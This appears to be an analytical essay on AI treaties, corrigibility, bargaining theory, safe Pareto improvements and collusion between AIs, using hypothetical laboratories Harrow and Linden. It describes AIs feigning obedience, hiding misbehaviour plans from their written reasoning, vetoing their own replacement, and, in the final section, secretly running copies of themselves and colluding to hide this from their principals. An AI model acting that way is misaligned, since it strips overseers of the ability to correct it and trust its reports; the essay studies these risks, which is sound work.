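*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of loyal AI. A law-following AI serves its principal but refuses to break the law. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever it expects its principal to benefit and thinks it can get away with it. A henchman may still avoid many crimes, because getting caught would be bad for its principal.

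O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to give AIs a strong general motivation to obey the law, without trying to write every law into code. They would start with the most important parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They make their strongest case for AIs that exercise government power, because officials often have legal immunity and lawsuits deter them less. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that governments should check that AIs obey the law before entrusting them with power.

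The idea of law-following AI extends easily from statutes to treaties. *Law-Following AI 1*, which introduced the idea, defined it as compliance with "some defined set of human-originating rules", and a treaty is one such set. The main difference is who has the duty. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law impose duties on the AIs themselves, without giving them the full rights of a person. Under *Treaty-Following AI*, only the states have duties, and the treaty is a limit built into what their AIs will do.

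States might want this because otherwise even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith. Its AIs might break the treaty on their own initiative to help it, and its rivals couldn't tell whether the government had ordered the breach and was denying it. *Treaty-Following AI* gives several reasons why AIs might cheat more readily than officials would. They wouldn't have moral objections, leak to the press, or fear sanctions or losing their careers, and they might hide the evidence better. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

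Suppose Harrow's directors tell such an AI to find out what Linden is doing with its new chips. It might reason like this before acting:

1. It notices that breaking into Linden's network would answer the question but might breach the agreement.
2. It finds the relevant clause and considers what the clause could plausibly mean.
3. If the clause is unclear, it looks at other rules of international law or at past rulings by a tribunal.
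4. It estimates how likely the break-in is to be a breach, and compares this with the level of legal risk that the agreement allows.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and suggests another way, such as reading the records that Linden has agreed to share.

Doing the full analysis for every action would take a lot of computation, so the AI could reserve it for doubtful cases and reuse earlier reasoning about similar ones.

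### Who decides what the treaty means?

Harrow's AI might conclude that reading Linden's unprotected files doesn't count as "entering" Linden's network, while Linden's AI concludes that it does. By default, AIs would apply the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, an interpreter reads the words in good faith, in their ordinary meaning and context, and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements and how the parties apply the treaty.

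These rules can allow several readings, and a neutral judge might choose a different one from a government's own lawyer. *Treaty-Following AI* concedes that states are unlikely to want AIs that ignore their interests entirely. Each side's AIs may therefore favour the reading that suits their side, and whether this matters depends on how much room for interpretation the treaty leaves.

If AIs learn from online records how states have applied a treaty, a state could also tamper with that evidence by flooding the internet with false records. A network called Pravda was publishing as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models, and in later tests leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. The AIs could reduce this risk by accepting only authenticated records.

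The parties could also write their own rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal of people to settle disputes. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so that the AIs had precedents before the first real dispute. People would then decide what the agreement means, but the tribunal's rulings could still drift far from what a principal signed. If that happened, being able to leave the agreement would matter more to the principal than being able to argue about it.

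### How would anyone know that the AI will refuse?

Understanding the treaty is probably the easier part. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while its later model o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. AI-written documents entered anonymously in a leading international law competition in 2025 also received average to superior scores from the judges, who found the writing clear but the legal analysis weaker.

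It is much harder to tell whether an AI that understands a treaty will keep it. Today's models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the parties could read it to see how an AI weighed a clause. But the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the right method for identifying a rule of customary international law, but had done a general literature search instead. In other experiments, researchers penalised models for openly planning to misbehave, and the models learned to leave those plans out of their written reasoning.

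Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that without ways to detect AIs that feign obedience, the approach may reward simulated lawfulness over actual lawfulness. This seems to me the most serious objection, because a treaty describes precisely how a deceptive AI has to appear when watched. The article on treaties recognises the danger, and adds that a sufficiently skilled AI might justify a breach so cleverly that people could not find the flaw.

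Inspectors could run some checks without relying on the AI's written reasoning. They could compare the weights running in a data centre with a version both sides had approved, have a certified third AI audit a random sample of decisions, and watch for computing that the written reasoning doesn't account for. These checks would show that Harrow was running the approved AI, but Linden would still depend on earlier tests to predict what it would do in a situation nobody had tested.

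*Treaty-Following AI* admits several loopholes:

- A government could give the forbidden job to another department's AI or to a private company. The treaty could cover every AI in the country, but that would need much more policing.
- An AI could argue that the treaty doesn't bind it, since it never signed and isn't legally a part of the state. The treaty could name the AIs it covers and make each state responsible for what its AIs do.
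- Ten AIs could each do a lawful piece of an unlawful job, and each could blame the others for the result.
- A treaty might cover today's AI but not the next model. If today's AI had to make sure that its successors also obeyed, it might need dangerous amounts of access and authority.

The article describes current AIs as probably too brittle and unreliable to use directly under such a treaty, and its proposal is meant for more capable ones.

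### Is refusing an order a failure of corrigibility?

An AI can turn down a task without resisting correction. Harrow's AI, for example, could refuse to break into Linden's network and then cooperate fully while Harrow retrained it to stop refusing.

One legal argument in *Treaty-Following AI* for holding states responsible for their AIs is that a state can, or should be able to, stop them at a moment's notice. This power is less of a problem for Linden than it sounds, because an AI that Harrow has switched off can't break into anything. An AI can therefore accept shutdown and still promise not to do something, but it can't do so with a promise to act, such as sending Linden a share of the profits every month, because switching it off would stop the payments.

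Retraining still creates a conflict. If Harrow can quietly train the refusal away, the promise gives Linden little assurance, but if the AI resists that training, it isn't corrigible. The AI could accept retraining while inspectors watched for changes, but then Linden would be relying on the inspectors rather than the AI's promise.

It is also harder to tell a refusal from a veto when an AI does most of the work of training the next one. Suppose Harrow wants a successor that ignores the treaty, and its AI refuses to help build one. If Harrow's engineers can do the job without it, this is an ordinary refusal. If they can't, the AI has a veto over its own replacement, even though it has done nothing to prevent its own shutdown.

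In one sense Harrow chose this limit, because its directors signed the agreement and deployed an AI that would keep it. An AI that refuses a single director who wants to break the agreement may be carrying out the board's decision. But if the whole board changes its mind, the limit binds Harrow against its wishes. This makes the promise useful to Linden, and it also means that Harrow gave up some control when it signed, even if it did so willingly. Domestic law is different because a legislature sets the limit and may impose it on a company that never agreed.

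The limits placed on an AI can also be bad. A reader of O'Keefe's post on agreements pointed out that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed any Jews it found to the Nazis. O'Keefe replied that the question was tricky and needed more analysis. A treaty could be unjust too, and if AIs carried it out without hesitation, there would be no official who might refuse. This is a reason to keep the power to retrain them, even though that power weakens the promise.

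### Promises that Harrow can withdraw with notice

A promise that Harrow can't break without warning may be enough for Linden, even if Harrow can eventually withdraw it. *Treaty-Following AI* doesn't settle how a party should be able to leave an agreement. The agreement could let either side leave for any reason after a fixed delay.

Suppose Linden cut back its network defences because of the agreement and needs 60 days to rebuild them. Harrow may leave at any time, but its AI must stay out of Linden's network until 90 days after Harrow gives notice. If Linden learns of the notice at once, it finishes rebuilding on day 60, with 30 days to spare. If the notice period were only 30 days, Harrow's AI could attack from day 30, and Linden would be exposed until day 60.

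Those 30 spare days are also the longest delay in detection that Linden can have without being exposed. If Linden doesn't learn until day 45 that the 90-day clock has started, it finishes rebuilding on day 105 and is exposed for 15 days. The notice period has to be at least as long as the time Linden needs to find out plus the time it needs to rebuild.

Advance notice also reduces what Harrow can gain by leaving. In the prisoner's dilemma, Harrow is tempted to leave by the 4 points it gets while Linden is still holding back. If Linden always has time to respond, Harrow goes straight from 3 points to 1, so it has no reason to leave.

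Even a notice period that is too short helps a little. If the scores are points per day, then under the 30-day period Harrow gets 4 points a day while Linden is exposed and 1 point a day after that, instead of the 3 it would get by staying. Leaving puts Harrow ahead for the first 45 days after the notice runs out and behind from then on. A patient laboratory would stay, unless it could do lasting damage during the 30 days of exposure, which might take only an afternoon if it already had a foothold in its rival's network.

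A 90-day rule inside the AI can't make Harrow wait if the directors can retrain the AI on day 1 and attack on day 2. One solution is to separate the powers that corrigibility usually combines. Harrow could switch off or retrain its AI at any time, but a gateway that neither side controlled alone would keep the retrained version offline for 90 days. Urgent safety repairs could go through sooner once inspectors had confirmed that they left the agreed limits unchanged. Harrow would give up only the ability to put a different AI online immediately. A hidden copy that didn't use the gateway would defeat this arrangement, as it would defeat most of the others.

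The right waiting period would be hard to choose and would change over time. If Linden's security staff left because the agreement made them unnecessary, Linden might need 120 days to rebuild the team, so a 90-day period would leave it exposed for 30 days. A longer period would protect Linden better but bind Harrow for longer if the agreement turned out badly. Harrow would therefore want the right to leave immediately if Linden cheated. But Harrow could then falsely accuse Linden to skip the wait, so a neutral party would have to judge the accusation quickly.

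### What would each kind of AI do if told to cheat?

Suppose Harrow's directors order their AI to put a foothold in Linden's network and tell nobody. The outcome depends on whether Harrow built the agreement into the AI and whether the AI is weakly or strongly corrigible.

| | Agreement not built in | Agreement built in |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly corrigible | Probably obeys if its task is to serve Harrow | Refuses, but doesn't resist if Harrow then retrains it |
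| Strongly corrigible | Obeys, and may help keep the foothold secret if Harrow's control depends on it | Refuses at first, but may help Harrow remove the limit |

Weak corrigibility by itself gives the AI no reason to obey or to refuse, so Linden has to know what other reasons its training has given it. Even if the AI refuses, Harrow can retrain it and give the order again, so Linden gains only a delay, or a warning if inspectors notice the retraining.

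A strongly corrigible AI is a worse partner for Linden. Because it actively helps Harrow stay in control, it might treat its own refusal as a fault to repair, tell the directors which part of its training caused the refusal, and help them remove it. It would have less reason to do this if it understood that Harrow wanted to keep the limit. If Linden knew it was dealing with such an AI, it would be wise to ignore the AI's promises and ask for a deposit.

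The result changes if the order comes from one director acting alone. If the AI's principal is Harrow as a company, a strongly corrigible AI has a reason to protect the board's control, so it might report the director to the board. A weakly corrigible AI with the agreement built in would refuse the order but might tell nobody.

Neither kind of AI should warn Linden of a planned breach unless Harrow has authorised the warning. A secret warning might protect the agreement, but it would pass Harrow's plans to a rival against Harrow's wishes. Harrow could solve this before signing by writing automatic warnings into the AI's mandate, so the directors would know in advance that the AI would tell Linden if ordered to breach the agreement. Linden would then have a reason to value the AI's honesty even if Harrow could switch the AI off, as long as the warning went out first.

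## Could bargaining make AIs accumulate more power?

Even if Harrow and Linden fully trusted each other's promises, they would still have to agree on who gets what. Neither would accept less than it could get without a deal, so a laboratory that would do well in a fight can hold out for better terms. Each laboratory's AI therefore has a reason to gather power before the talks begin, even if nobody expects a fight.

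### What arms are worth at the table

Suppose Harrow and Linden dispute a prize worth 1. A fight would destroy half of it, and the winner would take the rest. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of their total arms, where "arms" means anything that would help in a fight, including chips and footholds in the other's network.

If Harrow's chance of winning is *p*, a fight is worth 0.5*p* to Harrow and 0.5(1 − *p*) to Linden. These are their disagreement points. They add up to 0.5, so a deal saves the other 0.5. The *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard rule, picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. Here, the two sides share the saving equally, so Harrow gets 0.25 + 0.5*p*.

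With equal arms, each side gets 0.50. If Harrow doubles its arms and Linden does nothing, Harrow's chance of winning rises to two thirds and its share to about 0.58.

Now suppose arms cost 1 per unit. If Harrow buys *a* and Linden buys *b*, Harrow ends up with 0.25 + 0.5*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*. Buying slightly more raises its share at a rate of 0.5*b*/(*a* + *b*)², and Harrow keeps buying until that rate falls to 1, the price. Linden does the same, so each buys 0.125. Each gets half the prize and nets 0.375.

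If no deal were possible, Harrow would end up with 0.5*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*. This formula lacks the 0.25, which never depended on arms, so each side still buys 0.125 of arms but nets only 0.125. The deal triples what each side ends up with by preventing the fight, but it doesn't reduce the build-up.

To save that money, the AIs have to agree on restraint before they settle the split. If each laboratory stopped at 0.0625, half the usual amount, each would net 0.4375. But Harrow could then raise its net to about 0.459 by secretly buying about 0.114, and Linden's net would fall to about 0.364. The limit on arms therefore needs inspection and a penalty, as in the first game between the two laboratories. Another solution is to fix an equal split at the start, as long as later purchases can't reopen it.

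The more destructive a fight would be, the less each side builds up, because less would be left to win. If a fight would destroy 90% of the prize, each side buys only 0.025. If it would destroy 10%, each buys 0.225. Real laboratories would buy chips anyway to earn money, so the model describes only the part of the build-up meant for bargaining.

### When one side is rising fast

*Freeing Thucydides* warns that a rising state can't bind its stronger future self. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that this inability can cause a war if power shifts far and fast enough, even when neither side has any secrets from the other.

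Suppose the prize is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A fight this year would decide who gets both and would destroy a tenth of their value. Harrow would win 80% of the time now but only 20% of the time next year, because Linden is building a much more powerful AI. By fighting now, Harrow expects 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44. If Harrow waits, Linden can offer it at most the whole prize this year, and Harrow's share next year under the Nash rule will be 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23. Waiting is worth at most 1.23, so Harrow attacks.

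Linden would like to prevent this by giving Harrow all of this year's prize and half of next year's. Harrow would get 1.5 and Linden 0.5, whereas a fight is worth only 0.36 to Linden. But next year Linden could reopen the bargain and take 0.77. Harrow can foresee this, so it doesn't believe the promise.

An AI that could bind Linden's future systems would solve the problem, provided that Linden's directors couldn't retrain it once they were stronger. A restraint agreement could also help by slowing the shift. If Harrow's chance of winning fell only to 50%, its share next year would be 0.5. Waiting could then be worth up to 1.5 to Harrow, so Linden could avoid a fight without promising anything about next year's split. Linden would have to accept slower growth, but it would prefer that to a fight it would probably lose.

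### The race to commit first

A side can also improve its share by committing to a demand. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve or crash. *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote Plan A, argues that AIs could race to make similar commitments before their rivals do.

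Kokotajlo argues that an agent that chooses actions only by their expected consequences will give in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, and will make threats when it expects the other side to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does. Both sides would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each does better individually by committing early.

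An agent commits first if its rival learns of the commitment before making one of its own, which isn't necessarily the same as committing earlier in time. If neither has learned of the other's commitment, both may commit to not backing down.

Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each decide to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash solution. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of computing capacity, of which Linden's AI can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. Harrow's AI could hope for at most 100 units and Linden's for at most 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 and 33. If each AI has committed to the rule that favours it, they demand about 117 units between them, and each thinks the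 other is the bully.

One objection is that people also make threats, but few of their disputes end in disaster. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could make a devastating commitment by altering its code, could prove it more easily than a person could, and might be harder to punish. Another objection is that a clever AI would see the danger coming. He answered that the pressure to commit early could make it commit before it was clever enough to do so. He called these strong claims "weakly held" and wasn't certain that the problem was a big one. Nobody has observed a commitment race between powerful AIs, so the case rests on reasoning.

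Readable code could make the race for power worse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that if AIs can verify each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments become more credible and so more attractive, although cooperative commitments become possible too. Committing to fight is of little use without the means to fight, so competing to make such commitments would add to the arms race.

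One proposed remedy is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each side can confirm or withdraw it depending on what the other has done. But the sides might then race to decide what they will do at the end of the period.

### How two demands can clash

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes the steps that lead to such a clash. In the model, each AI eventually commits to a *bargaining program*, which decides what to demand based on information about the other AI's program. A simple program might be "If I can prove that the other program would give in, demand everything. Otherwise, accept no less than 50%, and fight if we disagree."

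Once each AI knows which program the other has chosen, bargaining begins. Each reports its demand and its *outside option*, which is what it will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the AIs split the resource. If they are incompatible, for example because one AI has locked in a demand for 50% and the other for 70%, each takes its outside option, which may be a fight.

Most of the danger comes earlier, before the AIs know each other's programs. At that stage an AI can do three things:

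- It can make a commitment, which may be partial. It might rule out accepting less than 50%, or hand the remaining decisions to a successor with particular goals, and leave the details until it knows more.
- It can open or close an information channel, such as a server run by a third party that both trust, through which it would learn of the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to prove its commitments.

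An AI might close its channel to avoid being bullied. Suppose Harrow's AI wants to follow a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will. Linden's AI might use the delay to commit to demanding 70%, but only if it expected Harrow's AI to find out and give in. Harrow's AI removes that incentive by closing its channel. But Linden's AI may close its own channel for the same reason, and then each can lock in a high demand without seeing the other's.

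A delay in verification can have the same effect. In DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% before either can see what the other has done. Each could have added a clause that withdrew its demand if the other's was incompatible. But such a clause would encourage the other AI to demand more, so both may leave it out.

The clash doesn't have to be all or nothing. One reader of the model suggested rules under which each side destroys part of what the other takes, in proportion to how far their demands overlap. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%. If one demands 70% instead, it ends up with 28% and the other with 9%, so demanding more leaves it worse off. But the other side loses even more, which might appeal to a rival that cares mainly about being ahead.

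DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither AI has private information, and that only two AIs interact. It also leaves out the developers' choices. It doesn't assume that the AIs will reach an equilibrium, so it can explain how a clash might happen but doesn't predict how often one would.

### Making a failed bargain less harmful

If AIs can't be sure of agreeing, they could still agree to make disagreement less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how they bargain that leaves every side at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however they would have bargained. They can adopt one without first agreeing on what is fair.

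Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, use the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can send an army or not, and each can demand the desert or refrain. An armed country scores 5 against an unarmed one, which scores −5, so both arm. Their scores are then:

| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
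| Country 1 refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to bargain well but whose choice it can't predict. The parliaments therefore agree to give their commissions new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and each must score the outcome where both demand the desert as −3, the score for war. The commissions now face the same payoff table as before, so they should choose in the same way. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1.

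The parliaments don't need to know how often that would happen. If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is one equilibrium of the game, war would break out one time in 16. The new instructions would then raise each country's average score from 0.75 to 1. If war were more likely, the countries would gain more.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones, and be able to check that the other hasn't armed. In this example, the safe Pareto improvement is itself a restraint agreement, because neither country raises an army.

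#### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is something an AI's principal doesn't care about but trains the AI to protect, so that rivals threaten it instead of something the principal does care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

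Suppose Linden's AI demands that Harrow give up a contract that is worth $4 million to whichever laboratory holds it. If Harrow refuses, Linden will spend $1 million on an attack that does $10 million of damage. Harrow's AI gives in to such threats 70% of the time. On average, Harrow loses 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = $5.8 million, and Linden gains 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = $2.5 million.

Harrow now trains its AI to care as much about Linden burning $1 million of its own money as about the attack. Linden's AI can threaten to burn the money instead of attacking, and Harrow's AI still gives in 70% of the time. Linden still gains $2.5 million on average, but Harrow loses only $2.8 million, because burning Linden's money does Harrow no harm.

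Linden has no reason yet to prefer the new threat. Harrow could give it one by making its AI just as likely to give in when Linden threatens to burn only $900,000. Linden would then gain $2.53 million on average from the harmless threat. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as an obstacle, because the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other. A larger discount could compensate Linden for the risk that Harrow's AI doesn't really care about the surrogate goal.

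Harrow still loses the contract 70% of the time. A surrogate goal protects against the damage when someone carries out a threat, but it doesn't stop threats from working.

#### Simulated wars

The AIs could also agree on a less destructive fallback if talks fail. They could simulate a war and accept its result, much as armies have sometimes let two champions fight in their place. In a method called *renegotiation*, each AI makes the same demand it would have made otherwise, but if the demands clash and the other AI has a similar program, both switch to a less harmful outcome.

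In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50%. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still disagree, but both then try to take over without using doomsday devices. This is not a good outcome, but it is better for both than if a doomsday device were used.

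### Would safer conflicts lead to more arms?

Safe Pareto improvements are sure to leave neither side worse off only if both sides bargain as they would have without the agreement. One critic gives the example of bandits who ambush a caravan. By default, the bandits are armed, the caravan gives in, and each side scores 3. If the bandits agree to come unarmed and the caravan agrees to respond as if they had weapons, each side scores 4. But a merchant who knows in advance that the bandits will be unarmed can choose guards who always resist. The caravan then scores 9 and the bandits −1, so the bandits do worse than if they had never agreed.

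DiGiovanni calls this a moral hazard, like that of a driver who takes more risks once insured, and discusses two conditions that might rule it out. The weaker one requires that an AI's demands not depend on whether the other side takes part. The stronger one also requires that they match what the AI would have demanded had it known beforehand that the other side would not take part. For example, suppose an AI demands 60% from every rival because it expects most of them to have made conflict harmless, and would otherwise have demanded 50%. It meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Researchers haven't settled whether the stronger condition is necessary.

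The same temptation could affect how much power an AI gathers, years before it bargains. In the arms example, suppose talks fail one time in five and lead to a real fight. Each laboratory still buys 0.125 in arms and now nets 0.325. If a simulated fight replaces the real one and the winner takes the whole undamaged prize, winning becomes more valuable, so each laboratory buys 0.15, or 20% more arms, and nets 0.35. Both are better off, but they have gathered more power, which gives anyone outside the deal more to fear.

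A different payout avoids this. The winner of the simulated fight could take only the half that would have survived a real one, and the two sides could split the other half equally. Each laboratory would then buy 0.125 and net 0.375. But they would have to strike another bargain over how to share what they saved, and Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise that players may disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use.

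*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, gives conditions under which each AI would choose to take part and they could agree on the same improvement. Under the resulting deal, no AI does worse than if it had given in completely to the other's demands. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, the proof assumes that the AIs commit independently of each other, that neither expects the other to punish it for taking part, and that each can verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances, which would be difficult for neural networks.

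### Payments instead of weapons

Newer work extends safe Pareto improvements to more situations. In a *token game*, the players first promise to act in the real game according to what they write down, then write down moves that have no effect by themselves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), by Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld, studies token games and other promises where the other side can detect a breach afterwards, including promises not to take particular actions.

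*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the players pay each other. In its version of Chicken, both drivers score −9 in a crash and 3 if both swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, they score 5 and 1. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first 8 and the second 0 if the first dares. Without a payment, conceding is always worse for the second driver than swerving, so they wouldn't do it. But the drivers can agree that if the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second will concede and the first will pay them 3. They then score 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1.

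If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise, so their average payoff is −2 instead of −9. The lottery can't eliminate crashes, because the drivers will play the token game the same way as the original only if it has the same structure.

Players can also bet with an outsider on the result of the token game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such bets make an improvement possible in essentially every game that isn't purely a contest over a fixed total. In randomly generated games, their methods, especially payments, found improvements much more often than earlier methods. These results show what binding agreements could achieve, but not whether real AIs would play a token game as they would play the original.

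Payments could also replace the build-up in the arms example. Harrow and Linden could agree to buy tokens from each other at the price of arms, and split the prize as if the tokens were arms. Harrow would still buy 0.125 tokens, because its own purchases wouldn't change what Linden pays it. Each laboratory would pay 0.125 and receive 0.125, so each would net 0.5 without building any arms. Inspectors would still have to make sure that neither was also buying real arms.

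### Can language models follow a surrogate goal?

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens harm, such as spending $100 on negative advertisements, and added a version of each in which the same person threatens to burn the money instead. They wanted a language model to give in to both threats equally often.

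Simply explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked better, as did splitting the job into three steps, each with a fresh prompt: detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. These two methods worked about equally well. In the three-step method, the model that made the final decision received only the translation, so it couldn't dismiss the original threat as harmless.

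The researchers also checked whether the models would start protecting money from burning when nobody was threatening them. In 1,216 such scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, and training on examples changed them by about 9%. An AI that wasted resources protecting its surrogate goal would serve its principal less well.

The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by 2026 standards. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable answers. The experiment tested only the target of the threat. It didn't show that a rival AI would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. If the rival didn't switch, the real threats would continue.

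Developers may also prevent their AIs from adopting surrogate goals later. DiGiovanni's agenda gives the example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and describes the added risk as minimal. That seems optimistic, because the AI would have to judge for itself whether the exception applied, and a badly trained AI might decide that it did while its directors were still trying to contact it.

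## When does an agreement between AIs become collusion against their principals?

So far each AI has bargained for its own laboratory. But Harrow's AI and Linden's AI may also want things that neither laboratory wants them to have, such as computing capacity of their own or protection from retraining. Suppose Harrow's AI inspects Linden's data centre under a restraint agreement and finds 6,000 chips running copies of Linden's AI that Linden's directors don't know about. Harrow's AI has secretly set aside 6,000 of Harrow's chips for copies of itself. It offers to keep quiet about Linden's chips if Linden's AI keeps quiet about Harrow's.

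This is a *side agreement*, a term that AIs agree on between themselves and keep secret from at least one principal. It is also *collusion*, which is cooperation between AIs that goes against their principals' wishes or that the AIs hide from them. Both laboratories may still be much better off than before the AIs started talking, so neither has an obvious reason to complain.

### Inspectors who take bribes

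Economists have long worried about deals like this inside ordinary organisations. In his 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Jean Tirole argued that coalitions can greatly affect an organisation's efficiency. Supervisors may put in less effort, and less information may travel up the hierarchy.

Suppose an owner pays a contractor 100 for a job and hires an inspector to find out what the job costs the contractor. The inspector finds that it costs 60. An honest report would save the owner 40, so the contractor would pay the inspector anything up to 40 to report a cost of 100. If the inspector accepts, the owner has paid for an inspection and learned nothing from it.

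The usual models of collusion involve this kind of lie about what an inspection found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include the case where the contractor pays the inspector to stop looking, so there is no finding to lie about.

Under a restraint agreement, each AI inspects the other, so the two can collude without any payment by staying silent about each other's violations. Rivalry should offer some protection, because an AI that is loyal to Harrow has no reason to help Linden's AI keep secrets. But if both AIs are disloyal, each can deter the other from reporting, because an AI that reported the other's hidden chips would probably expose its own.

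### Unwanted by whom?

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that collusion has no universal definition. The word generally refers to secretive cooperation at others' expense, as when firms fix prices and their customers pay more, and it tends to involve breaking a law, a rule or an ethical standard. For AI, they define collusion more broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

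The ordinary meaning of "collusion" may not fit AIs. It may make little sense to ask whether a simple trading algorithm intended to collude, and existing laws may not cover what it did. Colluding firms are normally tempted to compete with each other, whereas two AIs might have goals that are compatible from the start and conflict only with what people want. Economists and lawyers also distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they don't, but that distinction may not hold for AIs.

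Harrow's and Linden's AIs, for example, might collude without exchanging a message. If both laboratories had built their AIs on the same underlying model, each AI might reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so if it inspects carelessly, the other is more likely to do the same. Some decision theorists defend this reasoning when the players are very similar.

Or the AIs might not be cooperating. They might share a blind spot and overlook the same chips, and the directors would get the same useless reports. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether either AI would inspect more carefully if it expected the other to do so, as it would if they were colluding but not if they shared a blind spot.

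The broader definition doesn't specify whose wishes count. A chip supplier doesn't want any restraint agreement, but that doesn't make every such agreement collusion. Each AI acts for a principal, so the principals are the obvious people to ask.

### Control and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two problems that can arise when people let AIs act for them: an AI may fail to do what its own principal wants (a problem of control), or the AIs may fail to work well together (a problem of cooperation). AIs that collude against their principals work well together but don't do what their principals want, so collusion is a problem of control.

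In a *delegation game*, the AIs choose the moves, and each combination of moves has one set of scores for the AIs and another for the principals.

In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront, but loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beachfront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If they took different roads, one would score 6 and the other 2, an average of 4, so their failure to do this is a problem of cooperation. It is a problem of control if a car takes the motorway when its passenger would rather see the sea.

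Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each running from 0 to 1. Two concern control and two concern cooperation.

| Measure | Problem | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | Control | How closely an AI's preferences match its principal's |
| Individual capability | Control | How well an AI pursues its own preferences, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | Cooperation | How closely the AIs' preferences match one another |
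| Collective capability | Cooperation | How much of the possible joint gain the AIs achieve |

Sourbut and colleagues measure individual alignment by putting the AI's scores and the principal's on a common scale, then subtracting half the distance between them from 1. Identical preferences give an alignment of 1 and exactly opposite ones give 0.

An AI's individual capability is how far its score lies between the worst and the best it could get, given what the other AIs do. If its worst reply to them would score 0 and its best would score 4, an AI that scores 3 has a capability of 0.75. Collective capability is a similar measure for the group, running from the worst outcome that self-interested play could produce to the highest total the AIs could reach.

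In the first game between Harrow and Linden, control can be perfect while cooperation fails completely. Each AI does exactly what its laboratory wants, but each laboratory gets 1 instead of 3. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such cases can be almost as large as the game allows.

They also prove an upper limit on how far the principals can fall short of their best possible total. The limit is the sum of terms for misalignment between the AIs and their principals, the AIs' individual mistakes and their failure to cooperate, plus a remainder that disappears if the AIs all have the same preferences. Better cooperation reduces the cooperation term but not the misalignment term.

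### A secret deal that benefits both laboratories

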